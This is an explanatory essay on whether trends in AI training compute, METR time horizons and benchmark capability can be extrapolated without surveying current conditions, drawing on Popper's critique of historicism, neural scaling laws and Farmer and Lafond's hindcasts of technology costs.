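# Can trends in AI compute and capability be extrapolated without knowing current conditions?

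## What is being extrapolated, and what counts as a current condition

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity by extending its past rate of change. In artificial intelligence, forecasters apply it to the computation used to train models, the price of that computation, and the capabilities of the finished systems. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, classes the method as first-order forecasting. Zeroth-order forecasting, which is cruder, predicts the average of three to five similar past cases. First-order forecasting also needs a rate of change, which forecasters can use to calculate a value for any later year. People disagree about whether forecasters can do this without knowing current conditions, such as who is paying for the chips or whether the electricity will be available.

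One forecast of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a group that tests AI systems. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated the length of the software tasks that each of 12 leading models could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. That length rose from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (2025), doubling roughly every seven months. The paper extended the trend to 167 hours, a person's working month, and projected that models would reach it in mid-2029. Its discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction extends the range to mid-2031.

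This calculation required a list of models, release dates and test results, but not the number of chips on order, the laboratories' budgets or the state of the power grid. But the paper also says that its interval covers only noise in the measurements, and that most of the uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from doubt about whether the test tasks resemble real work. An appendix discusses what could change the trend, including limits on compute and the automation of AI research. So deciding how much to trust the date did require a survey of the industry in 2025.

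### Exponential growth and the straight line

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If its value now is $x_0$ and it multiplies by $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it stands at

$$x(t) = x_0 \, g^{t}.$$

Taking logarithms turns this into $\ln x(t) = \ln x_0 + t \ln g$, a straight line with slope $\ln g$. Forecasters therefore plot such series on a logarithmic axis, where each step up represents a multiplication, usually by ten. A straight line on METR's chart means exponential progress, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

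The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double, $\ln 2 / \ln g$ years. Growth of 4x a year means a doubling every six months, and the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured means growth of about 3.4x a year. The wait for a target value $X$ follows from the same equation:

$$t = \frac{\ln (X / x_0)}{\ln g}.$$

Only two facts enter on the right-hand side apart from the target: the present value and the growth factor.

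A forecaster can't use the equation to predict when the growth will stop. Many processes that look exponential turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its current estimates, gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data. With only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. Past values are therefore a poor guide to when growth will slow, and a forecaster who wants to anticipate a slowdown has to look at what drives the series.

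### The quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. An analyst can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the peak operations per second of each chip, the share of that peak the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the training run in seconds. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, estimated that training compute grows about 4x a year in a study of whether scaling could continue through 2030. For comparison, mobile phone adoption grew 2x a year at its fastest, and genome sequencing 3.3x. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as a baseline for future growth, which extrapolates the trend without considering current conditions such as bottlenecks or speed-ups.

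Hardware price-performance is the number of operations per second a chip delivers per dollar of its price. Price per token is what a provider charges to process or generate a token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. Providers usually quote it per million tokens. A trend in this price means little unless the analyst holds model quality fixed, because weak and strong models are different products.

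The other two quantities measure capability. The time horizon is the one in the METR forecast: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, $t$. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

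where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls off as tasks lengthen. When $t$ equals $h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon does not work for two hours, and usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person would. Nor does the figure carry over to all two-hour tasks, because METR draws its own mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

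The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 of them. Combining them is difficult because no model has taken every test, and old tests no longer distinguish between models once most score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a method from educational testing, in which a model of capability $C$ should score $\sigma(\alpha(C - D))$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$, and a statistical fit estimates all of these numbers at once. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or compute, so a steady rise in the ECI over time cannot be an artefact of an assumption about dates. Because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, a "doubling" of the ECI has no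 meaning, so analysts look for a linear trend, measured in points per year.

Each of these trends covers only what somebody has measured. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation is often reliable for the rate of progress on tasks that AI systems can already do at some minimal level, but bad for tasks they cannot yet do at all. He reprints a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do that omits programming, mathematics and image generation. A forecaster in 2016 had no data series to extend for those tasks. For such tasks, Erdil would reason from the compute, data and training signals they require, using the human brain as a guide. His objection applies even to a forecaster who knows current conditions perfectly, and it limits the rest of the argument to tasks that already have a trend to extend.

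### Three senses of "current conditions"

"Current conditions" can mean (a) the latest value of the series, (b) the present level and growth of its inputs, or (c) the circumstances that sustain those inputs. In the equation above, the latest value is $x_0$, the inputs account for $g$, and the circumstances determine whether $g$ will be the same next year.

The latest value for capability is often hard to establish. METR warns against treating its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without an estimate. It also describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. Companies also have unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released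 by early November.

Inputs are the things that go directly into making a model: money, chips, power, data and researchers' time. The growth factor of training compute is the product of the growth factors of its components. Epoch AI has split the trend this way. It considered including chip utilisation as a fourth component, growing at perhaps 1.1x a year, but left it out because only 22 models had usable figures. Capability is less directly linked to its inputs. Kwa and colleagues name compute and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research and note that the compute behind leading language models rose at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2. Their horizon trend comes entirely from that period, so it provides no evidence of what happens to the horizon when compute stops growing.

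Surroundings affect the series only through the inputs. The chips in a data centre and the electricity a training run draws are inputs. The surroundings include the factory capacity, export rules and interest rates that determine how many chips arrive next year, and the permits for new power lines. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which extends present trends to the end of the decade, lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the things that could change the path. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the supply of compute or electricity might suddenly drop. But Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve so far. That argument relies on the series itself, so it is only weak evidence about whether the surroundings will hold.

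### Level shocks and growth shocks

How much a forecaster loses by ignorance depends on which part of the equation the ignorance touches. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and some accident cuts it in half, once, after which growth resumes at the old pace from the lower value. This is a level shock: a one-off jump or drop that leaves the growth rate alone. If the quantity falls by a factor $k$, every later milestone slips by

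$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}.$$

When growth is 4x a year, a halving delays a milestone by $\ln 2 / \ln 4$ of a year, or six months, whether the milestone is one year away or ten. The delay would be shorter if developers later made up the loss. On the ECI, where the trend is linear without taking logarithms, the delay in years is the points lost divided by the points gained per year.

Suppose no accident happens, but growth falls from 4x to 2x a year and stays there. This is a growth shock, a lasting change in the growth rate. Each further tenfold increase then takes about 3.3 years ($\ln 10 / \ln 2$) instead of about 1.7 ($\ln 10 / \ln 4$).

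| Training compute, as a multiple of its starting value | Growth of 4x a year | 4x a year after a one-off halving | Growth of 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 100x | 3.3 years | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000x | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 10.0 years |

The last row corresponds to a real projection. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI projects that the largest models of that year will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest at the time of writing, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At 2x a year, the same increase would take a decade.

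Kwa and colleagues do the equivalent calculation for the time horizon. If the horizon starts at the 39 minutes measured for the model o1 and doubles every 218 days, it reaches one month after about eight doublings, or 4.8 years. That date would slip by 0.6 years if the true horizon were half the measured one, and by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. This is why the authors are not very concerned about errors in the measured level. Even a tenfold error, which they consider explicitly, would move the date by only about 1.9 years at their measured rate.

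Uncertainty about the latest value still matters if it is large enough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, the two ends of that range give dates for any later milestone that are 26 months apart. With the four-month doubling time that Anthropic gives for recent models, the gap is 15 months. The choice between the two doubling times has an effect of similar size. From 12 hours in February 2026, the trend reaches a working month around May 2027 with a doubling time of four months, and about a year later with one of seven.

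If growth slows at some future date, milestones due before that date are unaffected, and later ones are delayed in proportion to how long after it they were due. For example, if growth drops from 4x to 2x a year, a milestone due three years after the drop arrives six years after it instead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this pattern to capability, assuming that the growth rate of the time horizon changes in proportion to the growth rate of compute. It projects that OpenAI's compute will grow at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

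Such a shock can come from a gradual trend reaching its limit. Epoch AI found that leading training runs had lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit it expected developers to reach around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced it, compute growth would fall from 4x a year to about 2.9x, and a tenfold increase would take 2.2 years instead of 1.7. Developers could compensate by using more chips. Total compute would follow a smooth line up to the limit, so a forecaster would have to look at its components to see that one of them was about to stop growing.

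The two sorts of shock are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Progress on the time horizon seemed to speed up in 2024, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this may be because developers had begun training models to act over many steps. They think a lasting acceleration is more likely, but say the gains may have come from easy improvements that could be made only once, after which the old pace would return. They had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only seven leading models.

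Evidence about the inputs can help where the series alone cannot, if someone has access to it. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its research. A forecaster who followed only training compute would have had no reason to expect the acceleration. Outsiders have limited means of checking METR's explanation because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

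## Laws of direction and laws of function

METR's seven-month doubling time describes models that already exist. Whether a forecaster can extend it to 2029 without looking at the industry depends on what kind of regularity it is. A directional law states that a system changes in a certain direction or sequence, so its later states can be predicted without new information at each step. The Marxist doctrine that capitalism must give way to socialism would be a directional law if true. A functional law states how one quantity depends on others. For example, the pressure of a fixed amount of gas depends on its temperature and volume, so using this law to predict next Tuesday's pressure requires knowing Tuesday's temperature and volume.

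The difference mattered in a 1950s dispute over whether societies have laws of their own or whether social explanations must always reduce to the behaviour of individuals. Dray (1967), in *Holism and Individualism in History and Social Science*, calls the two camps holists and individualists, and counts the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, who published "Societal Laws" in 1957, among the holists. Opponents suspected that anyone who believed in laws of society must also believe in historical destiny. The holists replied that such laws can take various logical forms and need not be laws of development. One of their examples was Keynesian economics, which relates quantities such as national income and savings. An economist can accept such a functional law without believing that savings must rise or fall over time.

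Predicting from a directional law still requires some initial conditions. Suppose every society of a certain kind passed through stages A, B and C in that order. To predict that a particular society will reach C next, a historian has to know that it is of that kind and that it is now at B. She needs no further facts, however long the sequence is. Predicting from a functional law requires more information, because the forecaster needs the value of every input at the date being forecast, and usually has to forecast those values first.

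A forecaster with a directional law of AI capability would need to know the latest value of the series but not the inputs. The forecaster could also ignore the surroundings, but only if the law applied in all surroundings. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, a study of Marxist philosophy in Poland, distinguishes a law's validity from its applicability. The laws of hydrostatics remain valid where there are no liquids, but nobody can apply them there. The forecaster would therefore still have to check that the law's conditions held.

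### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known case against directional laws of history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" for an approach to the social sciences that treats historical prediction as their main aim. *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, a Farnam Street blog essay, reprints the main passages of his argument.

Popper distinguishes a law from a description. A law covers every case of a certain kind, so scientists can test it on new cases. The evolution of life on Earth, or of a human society, is one process that has happened once. A description of it, however accurate, is a single historical statement, and there are no new cases to test it on. Popper compares the historicist to someone who has watched a single caterpillar very carefully. Those observations would not help the observer predict that it will turn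 into a butterfly.

He then says that explaining an event takes both a law and initial conditions. Suppose a thread breaks. The law is that threads of this structure break under any weight above one pound, and the initial conditions are that this is such a thread and that the weight on it was two pounds. Someone who knows only the law can't say whether any thread will ever break.

Trends can be explained in the same way, and Popper accepts that explained trends exist. But such a trend lasts only as long as its initial conditions, some of which may themselves be trends. His example is Marx's claim that the means of production accumulate over time. That trend would be unlikely to persist in a rapidly shrinking population, and the population might shrink for non-economic reasons.

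Popper argues that the central mistake of historicists is to overlook that trends depend on conditions. They treat trends as laws and so come to believe in "absolute trends", which carry society in one direction whatever the conditions. Their forecasts are therefore unconditional prophecies, whereas a scientific prediction has the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow". Popper recommends that anyone studying a trend try to imagine the conditions under which it would disappear, which he thought historicists were incapable of doing.

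By that standard METR's extrapolation is not historicist, because Kwa and colleagues name conditions that could change their trend. Anthropic comes closer to treating the trend as absolute when it argues that a stall is unlikely because the curve has held so far, but it also allows that a shortage of compute or electricity could break the trend.

Jordan also reports Popper's point that practically no sequence of three or more causally connected events follows a single law. In AI, for example, a new chip factory opens, the price of computation falls, a laboratory trains a larger model, and the model completes longer tasks. Semiconductor engineering governs one step, market competition another, and the behaviour of neural networks a third. A smooth curve from the factory to the longer tasks would depend on all of them, and could change if any one of them did.

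### Forecasts and predictions

Jordan uses Popper's argument to separate three ways of being right about the future. A lucky guess rests on no evidence. A forecast is an estimate based on analysis of a trend. A prediction is a conclusion deduced from a law and known initial conditions. Jordan holds that forecasts always carry the proviso *rebus sic stantibus*, or "things standing as they are". A demographer who projects a population, for example, assumes that whatever determines births and deaths will stay much the same. She may well be right about the near future, but over longer periods the causes she left out, or never knew about, have more time to affect the population. Jordan adds that a forecaster who knows some of the conditions behind a trend can never be certain of having identified them all.

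METR's projection that models will reach a one-month time horizon in mid-2029 is a forecast in this sense. If they reach it on schedule, that will show that the trend lasted, which Jordan thinks is all a successful forecast can show. A successful prediction is also evidence for the theory behind it. Several years of accurate extrapolation would therefore not explain why the time horizon grows, and so would give only weak grounds for trusting the trend once conditions had changed.

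Another of Jordan's examples shows what a forecaster gains from having a law. The German historian Eduard Meyer had argued that natural scientists are no better placed than historians, since they know that lit dynamite explodes but can't say whether a particular person will die in the blast. Jordan replies that the scientist lacks only information. If she knew where the person was standing and how much dynamite there was, she could give a probability. The historian has no law that would let him use such facts. A forecaster who has only a trend line is in the historian's position. If she learns that power will be short in 2028, she can't calculate how this changes her forecast date, because power isn't in her equation, so she can only widen her interval by judgement.

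Jordan is equally critical of attempts to add up causes. If the forces are of different kinds and nobody knows the rule by which they combine, an estimate of their joint effect is a guess. Marx reasoned that labour-saving machinery was bound to keep enlarging the reserve army of the unemployed. Jordan thinks he went wrong because he missed some factors and had no common measure for weighing the others. This objection applies to only some models of AI progress. The components of training compute combine by multiplication, but nobody has an equally secure rule for combining compute, data and researchers' time into capability.

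### Predicting knowledge

In the preface to the 1957 book, Popper added a separate argument. The course of human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. So nobody can predict the course of history, so far as it depends on knowledge. An article on Mises Wire observes that this argument does not depend on Marxist doctrines. If it works, it refutes any theory that claims to predict the course of human history.

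Popper limited his argument to forecasts of historical developments that new knowledge could influence. It does not rule out conditional predictions, such as an economist's prediction that a certain development will occur under certain conditions.

AI capability depends in part on training methods that nobody has yet invented. A forecaster who extends a curve doesn't claim to know what these inventions will be, only that their combined effect will arrive at about the usual rate. An insurer similarly forecasts how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The comparison holds if progress consists of many small and fairly independent discoveries, whose irregularities average out, but it holds less well if a few discoveries account for most of the gains. Kwa and colleagues suggest that one change, training models to act over many steps, may explain the faster growth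 of 2024. If it does, the averaging is far from complete, and the date of the next such discovery is the kind of fact that Popper said nobody could predict.

### Replies to Popper

Some historical processes have happened more than once. Sanderson (1997), in *Evolutionism and its Critics*, defends sociological theories that find a direction in history. He doesn't discuss Popper, but his evidence bears on the claim that human history offers no new cases. He points out that agriculture arose in at least six and probably eight separate parts of the world, at remarkably similar times and with similar results, and he says the same of civilisation and the state. Researchers can therefore test a theory about the origin of farming on several cases.

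However, Sanderson does not defend directional laws in the strict sense. He rejects the idea that history moves towards a goal, and he thinks the best theories explain a directional pattern by its causes, as the sum of what individuals did in response to their conditions. On this account, the direction would change if the conditions did, as Popper says of trends.

His own forecast shows how little evidence there can be for a historical pattern. He noticed that theories of social evolution tended to be popular during long economic expansions and unpopular during contractions, and he predicted a revival around 2005 or 2010, after the next expansion had begun. His explanation was that prosperity makes intellectuals optimistic about progress. But he had only six phases since 1850 to check the pattern against, and he admitted that the expansion that began in 1897 didn't fit.

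AI probably does not offer many independent cases either. Several companies have built increasingly capable models, but they buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Eight firms following the same curve are therefore much weaker evidence for a law than eight regions that took up farming without contact with one another.

Other critics have complained that Popper was attacking a position hardly anyone held. *Historical Laws*, an essay on his book, asks "who has actually maintained what he is so efficiently destroying?" and objects that he gives very few references. A critic in Partisan Review (1948) had already called his "historicism" an amalgam because it grouped Marx, who wanted to apply scientific method to history, with Plato, who placed history outside the realm of reality. On one reading, Marx described tendencies and made no unconditional predictions, although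 Marxists have disagreed about how much to claim. Novack's *Understanding History*, a Marxist reply to Popper, maintains that history has regularities that people can use to foresee and shape the future.

The 1948 critic suggests that Marx's laws can be defended as descriptions of how capitalism works. On this reading, they hold for any capitalist period and would remain valid even if capitalism vanished. But the critic adds that stating these limiting conditions turns them from historical laws into conditional statements about what happens in a certain kind of economy. They therefore no longer support unconditional forecasts.

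The complaint has some force for AI, because the forecasters discussed so far all name conditions that could stop their trends. Few of them, if any, believe in an absolute trend. But Popper's claim that trends last only as long as their conditions is true whether or not anyone has denied it, and this claim is the argument against forecasting without surveying conditions.

Popper's concession that explained trends exist gives extrapolators their best defence. A forecaster who knows why a series has been growing can extend it for as long as the explanation holds, and she needs to know only the present facts on which the explanation depends. Epoch AI's work on the length of training runs provides an explanation of this kind. It accounts for part of the growth in compute and indicates roughly when longer runs should stop adding to that growth.

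Explaining one trend leads back to other trends that also need explaining. Capability grows because compute grows, compute grows because investment does, and investment depends on revenue and on what investors expect. The forecast is only as secure as the weakest of these trends. The forecast may even be one of the conditions the trend depends on. Jordan discusses self-fulfilling prophecies, in which something happens because people believed it would and acted accordingly. If investors pay for data centres because a chart shows capability doubling every few months, their belief in the chart helps to sustain the trend, and a loss of that belief could help to end it.

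### The distinction applied to examples

The second law of thermodynamics is the clearest directional law in science. The entropy of an isolated system, roughly the disorder of its parts, never decreases. For example, any gas released in a sealed box will spread out, wherever in the box it starts. Physicists have tested the law on many systems, so it passes Popper's test for a law. But it holds only on the condition that the system is isolated. A refrigerator can lower the entropy of its contents because it draws power from outside.

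The second law also doesn't give a rate, so a physicist can't use it to predict whether the gas will fill the box in a second or a year. For that she needs a law of diffusion, which is functional and requires the temperature, the pressure and the type of gas. Jordan reports that the Soviet theorist Nikolai Bukharin said Marxism could likewise predict the direction of social change but not the date, because Marxists did not claim to know the speed of social processes. A law that predicts only that capability will increase would be of little use to AI forecasters, who chart trends to estimate dates.

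Moore's law, by contrast, has both a direction and a rate, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Despite its name, it is a trend in Popper's sense, because it describes the history of one industry. Chip makers sustained it by paying for ever finer manufacturing. The trend is at least partly explained by Wright's law, under which cost falls as cumulative production rises. If production grows exponentially, analysts can derive a curve of this kind from Wright's law.

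A neural scaling law is a different kind of thing. It relates a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, to the compute that developers used to train it. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Time does not appear in this equation. A developer who trained the same model on the same data with the same compute in a different year should get the same loss. The law has a direction only in the sense that more compute gives lower loss, and it leaves open whether anyone will use more.

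Researchers can test a scaling law on demand. They can train 20 models of different sizes in one month, fit the curve to the smaller ones and check it on the larger ones. This gives them the new cases that Popper said a law needs. However, the constants hold only for a particular type of network and data, and a developer who goes far beyond the tested range of compute is extrapolating again, this time over compute. Forecasters also can't read capability directly from the law, because knowing how far loss will fall isn't enough to predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

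Even a perfectly reliable scaling law would not determine the future of AI. Roberts argues in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* that a domain can have laws and still be indeterministic. In this case the undetermined part is the amount of compute, which depends on decisions by companies, investors and governments.

The time-horizon trend is closest to Moore's law. It has a direction and a rate, and it describes a single history to which each new model adds a point. The success curve that METR fits to each model is a functional relation, but it describes one model at one moment and does not imply that the next model will have a longer horizon.

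| Regularity | Direction | Rate | What a forecaster must supply | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second law of thermodynamics | Yes | No | Assurance that the system is isolated | Directional law |
| Moore's law | Yes | Yes | Latest value, and assurance that the conditions persist | Trend, partly explained |
| Growth of training compute | Yes | Yes | Latest value, and assurance that the conditions persist | Trend, partly explained |
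| Neural scaling law | Only if compute changes | No | Compute at the date of the forecast | Functional law |
| Time-horizon trend | Yes | Yes | Latest value, and assurance that the conditions persist | Trend, with causes in dispute |

None of the AI regularities in the table is a directional law. Forecasters can get dates from the trends, but only by assuming that conditions persist. The scaling law depends less on surrounding conditions, but forecasters need a forecast of compute to get a date from it.

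### How a functional law can look directional

Someone looking at a chart can easily mistake a functional law for a directional one. Suppose training compute grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, so that $C(t) = C_0\,g^t$. Substituting this into the scaling law gives

$$L(t) - L_\infty = a\,C_0^{-b}\,g^{-bt}.$$

The left-hand side is the part of the loss that compute can remove. It now falls by the same percentage every year, so it forms a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis against the date. The slope of that line has size $b \ln g$, where $b$ comes from the scaling law and $\ln g$ comes from the growth of compute.

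Suppose $b$ is 0.05. A forecaster who observes a period in which compute grows 4x a year will see the removable loss fall by 6.7% a year and project that it will halve in ten years. The table shows what happens if compute grows at a different rate after her forecast.

| Growth of compute after the forecast | Yearly fall in removable loss | Removable loss left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 6.7% | 50% |
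| 2x a year | 3.4% | 71% |
| None | 0% | 100% |

The scaling law holds exactly in all three rows. Her forecast fails in two of them because she treated $b \ln g$ as a property of AI, although $\ln g$ depends on spending.

Capability measures can behave in the same way. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that each tenfold increase in compute added ten points to a model's ECI score. The score would then rise steadily by about six points a year if compute grew 4x a year, and by about three if compute grew 2x a year. The time horizon would grow exponentially if it rose as a power of compute, which is one way to arrive at the proportional relation that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes. These trends are steady because compute grows by a constant factor each year. If it grew by a constant amount instead, the same functional laws would give curves that flatten.

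When inputs grow steadily, a forecaster can't tell from the series alone whether progress depends on the date or on the inputs, because the two rise together. A longer record of steady growth doesn't help. Experiments that vary compute while holding the date fixed can help, as scaling studies do for loss. So can periods in which input growth sped up, slowed down or stopped. If capability stayed on its earlier trend through such a period, that would support extrapolating without a survey of inputs. If the trend changed along with the inputs, the forecaster would need a forecast of the inputs and some assurance that the relation between inputs and capability still held after the change. Economists call this last concern the Lucas critique, which says that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

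## Tests on past technology costs

Popper's argument shows that a trend can end when its conditions change, but not how often this happens. Researchers can estimate this frequency with hindcasts, in which they use only the data up to some past date to forecast a later value that they already know. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran thousands of hindcasts on the costs of products as different as transistors, polyester fibre and milk. They wanted to answer sceptics who ask why falling costs should not start to rise.

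"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" introduces the question with coal, nuclear power and solar panels. Adjusted for inflation, the price of coal has varied by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has roughly doubled or tripled since the industry began in the 1950s. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956, in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. The question is whether anyone could have forecast these changes from the price records alone, without studying mines, reactors or silicon.

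### Two models of the same trend

Let $p_t$ be the cost of a technology in year $t$ and $y_t$ its natural logarithm. If the cost changes exponentially, $y_t$ follows a straight line with slope $\mu$, which is negative when the cost is falling. A slope of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. Real costs never lie exactly on the line, so a forecaster has to assume something about the deviations.

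In a trend-stationary model, each deviation is temporary:

$$y_t = y_0 + \mu t + e_t.$$

The term $e_t$ is random noise, independent from one year to the next. If a shortage raises the price this year, next year's price will still be close to the line. In a random walk with drift, each year's cost starts from the previous year's:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Here the shock $n_t$ is permanent, so after $t$ years the cost equals the starting value plus $\mu t$ plus the sum of all shocks so far. Each $n_t$ is a small level shock of the kind that delays all later milestones by the same amount.

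Suppose a cost has been falling by 10% a year, and the fitted line puts it at $50 this year, but the actual cost is $65. The trend-stationary model gives a forecast of about $45 for next year, a 30% drop from the actual cost. The random walk model starts from $65 and gives about $59. For ten years ahead, the forecasts are $18 and $24, so the random walk forecast is still about 30% higher.

The trend-stationary forecaster needs only the line, which she could have fitted some years ago, but the random-walk forecaster needs today's value. The random-walk forecaster estimates $\mu$ as the average yearly change over the last $m$ years, which equals the total change divided by $m$, so her central forecast depends on only two costs, the latest one and the one from $m$ years earlier.

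An earlier study, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), used fitted lines. Its forecast for the cost of electricity from home solar panels, fitted to data for 1977 to 2009, begins with a sharp drop in the first year because solar costs had risen above the line in the late 2000s and the model returned them to it immediately. Industry experts expected the rise to be brief, but the model would have produced the same drop whatever they expected.

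Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast more accurately on average, especially over short periods. Most of their series are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models, so the evidence for the random walk is its forecasting accuracy. This suggests that forecasters need one kind of current condition, the latest value of the series.

Solar power shows how an out-of-date starting value can distort a projection. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, compared their forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which climate researchers use to project energy systems and emissions. In 85% of the solar scenarios, the investment cost in 2040 was above Baumgärtner and Farmer's median. Many of the scenarios had started from costs that were already too high. When Baumgärtner and Farmer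 corrected the starting values, their median agreed well with most of the scenarios, because the modellers had assumed reasonable rates of decline.

### How fast the errors should grow

A random-walk forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is the latest value plus $\tau$ times the estimated drift. New shocks will push the cost away from this path, and the estimate of the drift will itself be somewhat wrong. Farmer and Lafond derived the size of the combined error:

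$$\text{mean of }\frac{\mathcal{E}^2}{\hat K^2} = c\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right), \qquad c = \frac{m-1}{m-3}.$$

On the left, $\mathcal{E}$ is the forecast error in logarithms and $\hat K$ is the forecaster's estimate of the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Dividing by $\hat K$ puts steady and volatile technologies on the same scale, so their errors can be pooled in a single test.

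The term $\tau$ comes from future shocks. The squared error from independent shocks grows in proportion to the number of years forecast, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term $\tau^2/m$ comes from error in her estimate of the drift. If that estimate is off by one percentage point a year, her forecast is off by about 20 points after 20 years, so the error grows in proportion to $\tau$ and the squared error in proportion to $\tau^2$. A longer record reduces this term. The two terms are equal when $\tau = m$, so uncertainty about the growth rate adds more error than future shocks once she forecasts further ahead than the length of her record.

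The factor $c$ is needed because she also has to estimate $K$. It is 2 when $m$ is 5 and about 1.15 when $m$ is 16.

The formula assumes that the true drift never changes, so it doesn't allow for growth shocks. Comparing the errors it predicts with real ones therefore tests whether growth shocks have been frequent and large enough to spoil forecasts.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. The series cover chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. For each year in each series, they used the six most recent costs, which give five yearly changes ($m = 5$), to forecast every later year in the data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They chose such a short window to allow more tests, and did not expect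 it to give the best forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute the difference to autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast decline tends to be followed by another. They replaced the shock $n_t$ with $v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, so a fraction $\theta$ of last year's shock recurs this year. With $\theta = 0.63$, the predicted errors matched the real ones well across horizons of up to 20 years. Some of the autocorrelation may come from how statisticians compile the data, because averaging a random walk over each year produces autocorrelation even if its steps are independent.

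The value $\theta = 0.63$ is the weakest part of the result, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the errors. When they estimated $\theta$ from the individual series, the average was about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value as an explanation for the overall distribution of errors. They say they can't tell whether the model is correctly specified. The higher figure may also reflect some changes in drift that the model leaves out.

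Autocorrelation has little effect on the central forecast. When Farmer and Lafond accounted for it in their forecasts, the errors shrank by only a few per cent. It has more effect on the error bars. With $\theta$ at 0.63, the typical error over long horizons is about 1.4 times as large as with independent shocks.

The data also contain several clear structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model or remove these breaks, so their results include the forecasts that breaks ruined. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. They argue that long-term trends tend to be consistent, and that a forecaster can extend them without direct information about why a particular cost rose or fell.

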